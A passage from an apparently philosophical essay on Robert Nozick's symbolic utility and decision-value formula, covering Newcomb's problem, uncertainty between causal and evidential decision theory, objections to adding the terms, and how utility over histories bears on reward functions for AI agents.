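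Susan Hurley raised a serious difficulty, which Barron discusses. If people give weight to evidence, their judgements about the disease case should shift with the stakes, as their judgements about Newcomb's problem do, but she held that the disease judgements do not shift. Her explanation was that people who take one box imagine they are cooperating with the predictor, although the problem includes no information about what he wants. In the disease case there is only a gene, with which nobody can cooperate. Barron replies that cooperation depends on evidence, since a player treats her own willingness to cooperate as a sign of the other's. That may be true of two similar players, but it does not explain why the disease case should feel different.

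An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky bears on Hurley's claim. Nozick cited their 1984 paper, *Causal versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, as the only psychological study he knew of that tried to separate causal and evidential connections. Quattrone and Tversky asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could. They then told the students that there are two types of heart, one associated with a longer life, and that exercise affects tolerance of cold differently in each type. Some students heard that people with the better heart tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and the others heard the reverse. After a short ride on an exercise bicycle, the students put their arms back in the water. On the whole, their times moved in the direction they had been told indicated a better heart, but only nine of the 38 said they had tried to change them.

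Keeping an arm in cold water does not change a person's type of heart, so the wish to cause a longer life cannot explain the result. People apparently do act to get good news, even in a case much like the disease example. But most of the students denied trying to do this, so the experiment gives little support to the view that such behaviour is rational.

It also does not isolate symbolic motives. Holding out longer might have symbolized being strong and healthy as well as being evidence of it, and either motive would have had the same effect. To separate them, an experimenter could first give the students a reliable heart scan, so that their tolerance of the water provided no new evidence about their health. If they still changed their times in the direction associated with health, a wish for good evidence could not be the reason, and a symbolic motive would be more plausible.

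### Problems with adding the terms

The theory does not fix the weights. Nozick said he would welcome a theory that restricted them, and compared them to an agent's initial probabilities and the content of her preferences, which decision theorists also leave open. The comparison is fair, but he also allowed the weights to differ between types of situation. If they can change freely, some set of weights will fit almost any choice after the fact. His prediction about Newcomb's problem is testable only if the agent keeps the same weights while the prize changes.

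The terms also overlap. When an act causes an outcome, it usually makes the outcome more likely given the act, so EEU already includes the act's causal effects. Nozick suggested restricting EEU to what remains once we remove those effects, and restricting symbolic utility in the same way. He put this as a question, and the answer affects what an agent should do. Suppose we replace EEU with EEU − CEU, which is one simple way to remove the overlap. An agent who sets both Wc and We at 0.5 then has a decision-value of

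0.5 × CEU + 0.5 × (EEU − CEU) = 0.5 × EEU

and acts exactly like a pure evidentialist. In Newcomb's problem she now switches at $980,000 instead of $490,000. With the original formula, the overlap does no harm in everyday choices. CEU and EEU are then equal, and if their weights add up to 1 they give the ordinary expected utility.

Adding the terms also requires a common scale. Nozick proposed measuring utilities in purely causal situations, where acts neither indicate nor symbolise anything relevant, and then using those numbers in all three terms. MacAskill and colleagues give a similar answer for CEU and EEU, which can use the same values for outcomes because the two decision theories differ only over probabilities. This works well for CEU and EEU, but the size of the symbolic term still depends on the unknown fraction of utility that passes to the act.

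### Uncertainty between decision theories

Later philosophers developed the confidence reading that Nozick had passed over. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that we can make sense of conflicting intuitions about two well-known cases if agents should take their uncertainty about decision theory into account. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking is harmless. Most people think someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, as causal decision theory recommends. In the Psychopath Button, a man can kill all psychopaths by pressing a button, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he should not press it, although causal decision theory may tell him to. MacAskill's explanation is that people can favour causal decision theory and still hedge when more is at stake according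 to evidential decision theory.

Suppose the first box in Newcomb's problem holds $980,000 and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. The two acts then have equal expected value under evidential decision theory, while taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more under causal decision theory. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even someone 90 per cent sure of evidential decision theory should take both boxes, since she loses nothing by its standards. If the first box is empty, someone 90 per cent sure of causal decision theory should take only the second box, for the same reason. Neither theory alone gives both verdicts, but Nozick's formula does for any positive Wc and We.

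The confidence reading leads to a regress. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct may also be unsure how to weigh them, and then how to deal with that uncertainty. Nozick answered that if she has some confidence in another definite principle, she should add it to the formula. His preferred reading partly avoids the problem, because the weights no longer measure doubt. When a reader made this point in the comments on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, MacAskill's online summary of his own theory, MacAskill agreed that Nozick's rule was a rival to causal and evidential decision theory, not a way of handling uncertainty between them. But an agent can still doubt Nozick's rule, and then she faces the regress. MacAskill accepts that there is a regress but thinks it harmless. In later work, he and his co-authors call it a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument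 that someone can solve it.

Their main conclusion, which they reach without using symbolic utility, is that an altruist should usually follow evidential decision theory even if she thinks causal decision theory much more likely to be correct. They replace the money with doses of a cure, one in the first box and ten or none in the second. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, taking only the second box saves 8.8 more lives on the evidential calculation and one fewer on the causal calculation. In a very large universe, many similar people may face similar choices, and an agent's choice is evidence of what they will do. If 1,000 of them, herself included, are sure to choose alike, the evidential advantage grows to 8,800 lives, while the causal disadvantage is still one. She should then take only the second box if her confidence in evidential decision theory is above about 0.0001. Nozick's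 formula gives the same threshold for We, so an altruist who gives the evidential calculation even slight weight would nearly always act as an evidentialist in such cases.

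## Whether a model of an agent's values needs a separate symbolic term

An ordinary utility function can seem able to do everything that symbolic utility does. Suppose someone cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma because it stands for being a cooperative person. A modeller can include that meaning in the outcome, changing "I win" to "I win, having acted as a cooperative person", and assign it a higher utility. Expected utility then covers the symbol, and the separate term in the formula for decision-value is unnecessary.

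Nozick knew this reply and noted that many writers assume an act's consequences can include anything, even how it feels to do it, the fact of having done it, and the moral rules it falls under. He argued against this assumption by appealing to how symbols behave under risk, the influence of the other options, and the part an agent's reasons play in the value of her act.

### A tenth of a chance

In expected utility, a one-in-ten chance of a goal worth 100 adds 10 to the value of an act. Nozick denied that symbolic utility scales with probability like this. An act with a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all, so its symbolic utility cannot be a tenth of the goal's. He concluded that symbolic utility needs a place outside the expected-utility formula, which scales every value by its probability.

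Suppose a family can bring home a soldier's remains from a battlefield. If the remains are certainly his, the burial stands for his return and is worth 100 to them. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they are, the burial may not stand for his return, and so may be worth nothing rather than the expected 10. Uncertainty can also create meaning. The body in a tomb of an unknown soldier is very unlikely to be any particular family's son, yet it can stand for all the sons because nobody knows whose it is. Nozick noted that danger can likewise make an act stand for courage or foolhardiness.

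People evidently care about the chances themselves, but a defender of ordinary utility can treat those chances as part of the outcomes. "We buried remains that we knew were his" and "we buried remains that might have been his" are then different outcomes, and the family can value the first at 100 and the second at 0.

Nozick's own example was the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure thing. Suppose a man prefers £3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of £4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of £3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, his first preference requires

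u(£3,000) > 0.8 × u(£4,000)

and his second requires

0.25 × u(£3,000) < 0.2 × u(£4,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives the reverse of the first, so no utilities for the two sums fit both choices. Nozick explained the choices by proposing that certainty has a symbolic utility, which is lost when both options become parts of a larger gamble. He considered this kind of loss characteristic of symbolic utility.

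That inference is weak, because a man who simply misjudges probabilities could make the same choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists misjudging high and low probabilities among the systematic errors that prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, models better than standard rational choice theory does.

Describing the outcomes more finely can also fit the man's choices. Suppose he values £4,000 at 100, £3,000 won by chance at 75, and £3,000 he was sure of getting at 85. The sure £3,000 then beats an 80 per cent chance of £4,000 by 85 to 80, and in the second pair a 20 per cent chance of £4,000 beats a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 by 20 to 18.75. But decision theorists measure utilities by offering outcomes as prizes in gambles, and nobody can offer a 25 per cent chance of £3,000 that the winner was sure of getting.

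In a footnote, Nozick proposed a way of measuring utilities without using guaranteed outcomes. We ask the man what probability *p* would make a half chance of £3,000 as good as a half chance of a further gamble, which pays £4,000 with probability *p*. He will answer 0.75, whereas he would have answered 0.85 if the comparison had been with £3,000 for certain. The method works only if fractions other than a half give the same answer. If they do, the difference between the two answers measures what certainty is worth to him, whether we call that value symbolic utility or a feature of the outcome.

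Two of Nozick's other examples are consistent with expected utility theory. People worry more when inflation rises from 9 to 10 per cent than from 16 to 17, because double digits stand for inflation out of control. If we counted in base eleven, the threshold would be elsewhere. Eliminating the last instance of an evil also seems to matter more than reducing the number from two to one. Symbolism may well explain these jumps, but an ordinary utility function can include a jump wherever the agent's preferences have one.

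### What else the agent could have done

Nozick next supposed that his opponent would represent symbolic utility as a fixed amount added to each of an act's payoffs. He objected that no amount attached to the act alone can represent its meaning, because that meaning depends on what else the agent could have done, the payoffs of those alternatives, and the options open to other people.

Consider a guest who likes cake but feels that taking the largest slice on the plate stands for greed, which counts 3 against it.

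| Slice | Pleasure of eating it | Total with three slices on the plate | Total with the large slice gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Large | 8 | 8 − 3 = 5 | – |

Suppose someone offered three slices of different sizes takes the medium one, but takes the small one if the large one has gone. A single utility for each slice cannot explain this, since the medium slice would have to be both better and worse than the small one. But a utility function can assign different values to "a medium slice when there was a larger one" and "a medium slice when it was the largest". Nozick's argument therefore rules out adding a fixed amount to each slice's utility, but it does not rule out including the available options in the description of the outcome.

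*Nozick's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, reports an objection by the philosopher Jerry Gaus. In game theory, the payoffs are supposed to represent everything a player cares about. If cooperating has value in itself, the payoffs should include that value, and the players may then no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose you get 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if you alone defect and 0 if you alone cooperate. Now add 2.5 for cooperating with someone who also cooperates. You then get 5.5 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 5 by defecting, so it is best to do what you expect the other player to do. This is a Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

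The LessWrong essay answers that a game tree, which shows the order of moves and what each player knows, can capture symbolic utility where a table of payoffs cannot. However, its solution gives each side a payoff of 1.05 when both cooperate, against 1 for merely surviving, so it includes symbolic utility in the payoffs, as Gaus said it should. Nozick let the symbolic utility of cooperating vary with what the other player does, and a modeller can enter those amounts in the cells of a table.

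A better answer to Gaus is that cooperating stands for being a cooperative person partly because defecting would have had a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt above, defecting against a cooperator no longer has the higher payoff, so someone who saw only the new payoffs could not tell why cooperating had the extra value. The modeller has to keep the original payoffs, work out from them what each act symbolises, and then add the symbolic utility. This is a good reason to record symbolic utility separately, but not to adopt a new rule of choice, because Gaus's players and Nozick's can end up with the same totals and make the same choices.

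### Reasons and the regress

The value of an act can depend on why the agent does it. A gift given out of kindness, for example, may be worth more than the same gift given for show. Nozick argued that counting this extra value among the consequences of giving changes the agent's reasons for giving. This makes it a different act, whose value depends on the new reasons. Counting that value as a consequence changes the reasons again, and so on without end.

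An endless series can still have a definite sum. If a gift is worth 10 for the help it brings, and the giver's satisfaction is worth half of the act's total value, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20. The regress is a problem when counting the value of a motive destroys that value. Suppose kindness adds 6 to the value of a gift, but only if the giver is not acting to get the 6. She then has no stable value to assign to the gift, because she loses the 6 if she counts it and leaves out something she values if she doesn't.

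This is a problem for an agent who calculates, but not for an observer who models her. Recording that a woman values giving from kindness does not give her a new reason to give. A separate symbolic term would not help the agent either, because if she counts the symbolic utility of kindness, she is still giving partly for the sake of that utility. Nozick recognised that, similarly, people who openly act to maintain a self-image weaken that image.

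Nozick's own remedy was to make the utility of an outcome conditional on the agent doing the act for certain reasons and on the act, done for those reasons, bringing the outcome about. He compared this to an auction, where a bidder may value the prize less on learning that he has won, since other well-informed people evidently thought it worth less. But the utility of an outcome given a motive is very hard to distinguish from the utility of an outcome that includes the motive, which is what his opponents proposed. Nozick also objected that even if each fact about an act can be listed as a consequence under some description, no single description need include them all, but a modeller needs only the facts that the agent cares about.

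### The price of finer outcomes

Nozick pointed out a problem with describing outcomes in fine detail. If an outcome includes the path that led to it, the same outcome can never occur at two places in a decision tree, which makes it hard to state general rules for consistent planning.

An example in *Nozick's Dilemma* illustrates the drawback of appealing to symbolic meaning. An examiner has white papers and blue papers, and knows only that one colour is easier. Group A already has the white papers, so she plans to give the blue ones to group B. Then she learns that blue is easier. According to the essay, most people would now divide the blue papers between the groups. That policy favours group A from the start, since A keeps the whole advantage if white is easier and shares it if blue is. One could defend the examiner by saying that knowingly giving one group the easier paper stands for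 favouritism, while doing so blindly does not. If these count as different outcomes, she has been consistent, but the same defence would excuse almost anyone who abandons a plan.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the problem for utility functions over whole sequences of events. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, we might infer that she gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. But a function that assigns a utility of 1 to that sequence and 0 to all others fits her purchases just as well, and we can't use it to predict what she will buy next.

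A separate symbolic term does not avoid this problem, because Nozick left both the weights and the meanings open. Either kind of model needs limits on what may count as a symbol. The cake example has such a limit, since only the largest slice carries a symbolic penalty. If the host adds an extra-large slice worth 10, the penalty reduces its value to 10 − 3 = 7. The model then predicts that the guest will take the large slice, worth 8, and it is wrong if she takes the medium one.

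### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Wesley Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defended Nozick by considering how theorists construct a utility scale. He drew on the philosopher F. P. Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Ramsey called a proposition ethically neutral if the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it is true.

For most people, "the coin will land heads" is neutral. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday to a bicycle, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails or the other way round. She must think heads and tails equally likely. The coin can then be used to compare the strengths of her preferences. If she is indifferent between a gamble with prizes *a* and *d* and a gamble with prizes *b* and *c*, then

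½u(*a*) + ½u(*d*) = ½u(*b*) + ½u(*c*), and so u(*a*) − u(*b*) = u(*c*) − u(*d*)

The method fails if the prizes depend on whether her father survives an operation. She may refuse a bet that wins her a holiday if he dies, however likely she thinks his death is, and her answers would reflect her feelings about him as well as about the prizes.

Cooper argued that symbolic utility resembles propositions that are not neutral. Ramsey had to recognise such propositions to lay the foundations of expected utility, so symbolic utility belongs to "the apparatus that constructs expected utility". On this view, theorists can neither reduce it to expected utility nor ignore it. Cooper concluded that decision-value should replace expected utility as the central idea of normative decision theory, and that expected utility is a good enough approximation when symbolic utility is not involved.

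The last claim fits Nozick's formula, but the argument for irreducibility is less convincing. People care about many propositions for their own sake without treating them as symbols, as when a daughter wants her father to live. Besides, something kept out of a measuring procedure can still be measurable, just as a shopkeeper who empties the pan of a balance before setting it to zero can then weigh what was in it.

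Nozick's symbolic utility is also hard to measure. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that some symbolic meanings involve fantasies that cannot possibly come true, and that it is unclear how to assign utilities to impossible situations. Nozick replied only that he would not rule out high utilities even for incoherent situations. To calculate the symbolic utility of the candle the woman lights for her drowned brother, we need the utility of his being safe at home, which nobody can offer her as a prize. The ordinary theorist needs only the utility of lighting the candle, and can find it by asking what she would give up to light it.

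### States, acts and histories

How much a utility function can represent depends on what it assigns utilities to. Suppose an agent has one book, has promised it to either Ann or Ben, and cares only about keeping the promise.

| History | Final state | Utility of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Promises Ann the book and gives it to Ann | Ann has the book | 10 |
| Promises Ann the book and gives it to Ben | Ben has the book | 0 |
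| Promises Ben the book and gives it to Ann | Ann has the book | 0 |
| Promises Ben the book and gives it to Ben | Ben has the book | 10 |

If the final state records only who has the book, no utility function over final states can represent this agent, because it would have to rank Ann's having the book above Ben's in the first two rows and below it in the last two. A function over histories can represent her, and it can also depend on the acts she performs and the options she turns down. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) contains a formalism of this type, in which the utility of an event depends on the agent, the history and the time.

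The choice matters in artificial intelligence because many systems maximise a total of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state *s* and action *a*:

U = R(*s*₁, *a*₁) + R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such rewards cannot easily express a desire to keep a promise unless designers include the relevant history in each state. If the state records "promised to Ann", the difficulty with the book disappears.

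None of this makes promise-keeping symbolic, since histories matter to people for many reasons, including fairness and gratitude. A function over histories also doesn't explain a symbol when there is one. It can assign 5 to lighting a candle on the anniversary of a drowning, but it contains no link between the candle and the brother. Suppose the woman learns that he had robbed their parents, and no longer wishes him home. On Nozick's account, the candle loses its symbolic utility, and so does every other act that stood for his return, such as keeping his room ready. With a bare list of histories, the modeller would have to revise each affected entry separately, and couldn't tell from the list which entries those were.

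The best argument for a separate symbolic term is that a model that includes what an agent's acts stand for can predict how her choices will change, whereas describing outcomes in more detail can reproduce the choices she has already made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related argument about preferences in general, that unless we know people's reasons for their preferences, we are unlikely to model how those preferences extend to new options. They propose a model in which a person evaluates the options by several distinct standards, combines the results where she can, and then decides. Nozick's formula also separates kinds of value before combining them, but his weighted sum ranks every pair of options, whereas their model allows some to be incomparable.

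Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to divide utility into parts. His main principle is that once we fix a variable's immediate effects, only its causes can make a further difference to its value. When we learn that a causal link is missing, the principle lets us revise a few local utilities and keep the rest. He notes that the principle allows a state's history to affect its value, and that it can accommodate an ethics of motives if the graph includes the motive.

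In his introductory example, Vassend argues that if you discover a headache pill does nothing for headaches, the utility of taking it should no longer depend on whether you have a headache. Nozick could disagree, since a person might value a useless pill more when her head aches because taking it stands for being looked after. Vassend's formal condition allows this if the headache is a cause of her taking the pill. But the arrows in his graph represent only causes, so the graph could include the extra value without showing where it comes from.

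### Direct uses of symbolic utility

Neither Zhi-Xuan and colleagues nor Vassend cites Nozick, and the resemblances do not show that he influenced them. His theory of symbolic utility seems to have had little direct effect on work on artificial agents.

*Nozick's Dilemma* uses symbolic utility directly, mainly to explain human behaviour. One vote almost never changes an election and takes some effort to cast, so someone who cared only about the result would stay at home. The essay suggests that people vote because taking part symbolises belonging to a democracy or a political group. Its only remark about AI is that, because people have symbolic utilities and can act inconsistently on principle, it would be interesting to replace human decision-makers with agents, such as AI systems, that follow utilitarian decision theory. This remark treats symbolic utility as a human weakness, although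 Nozick included it in his account of rational choice. It also overlooks the people for whom the system decides. If they care about what a decision stands for, a system that ignores this will leave out part of what they want.

Nozick is much better known in this field for Newcomb's problem than for symbolic utility. The problem is a standard test for people who study functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if settling what its decision procedure will do wherever that procedure runs. They cite his 1969 paper as the source of the problem.
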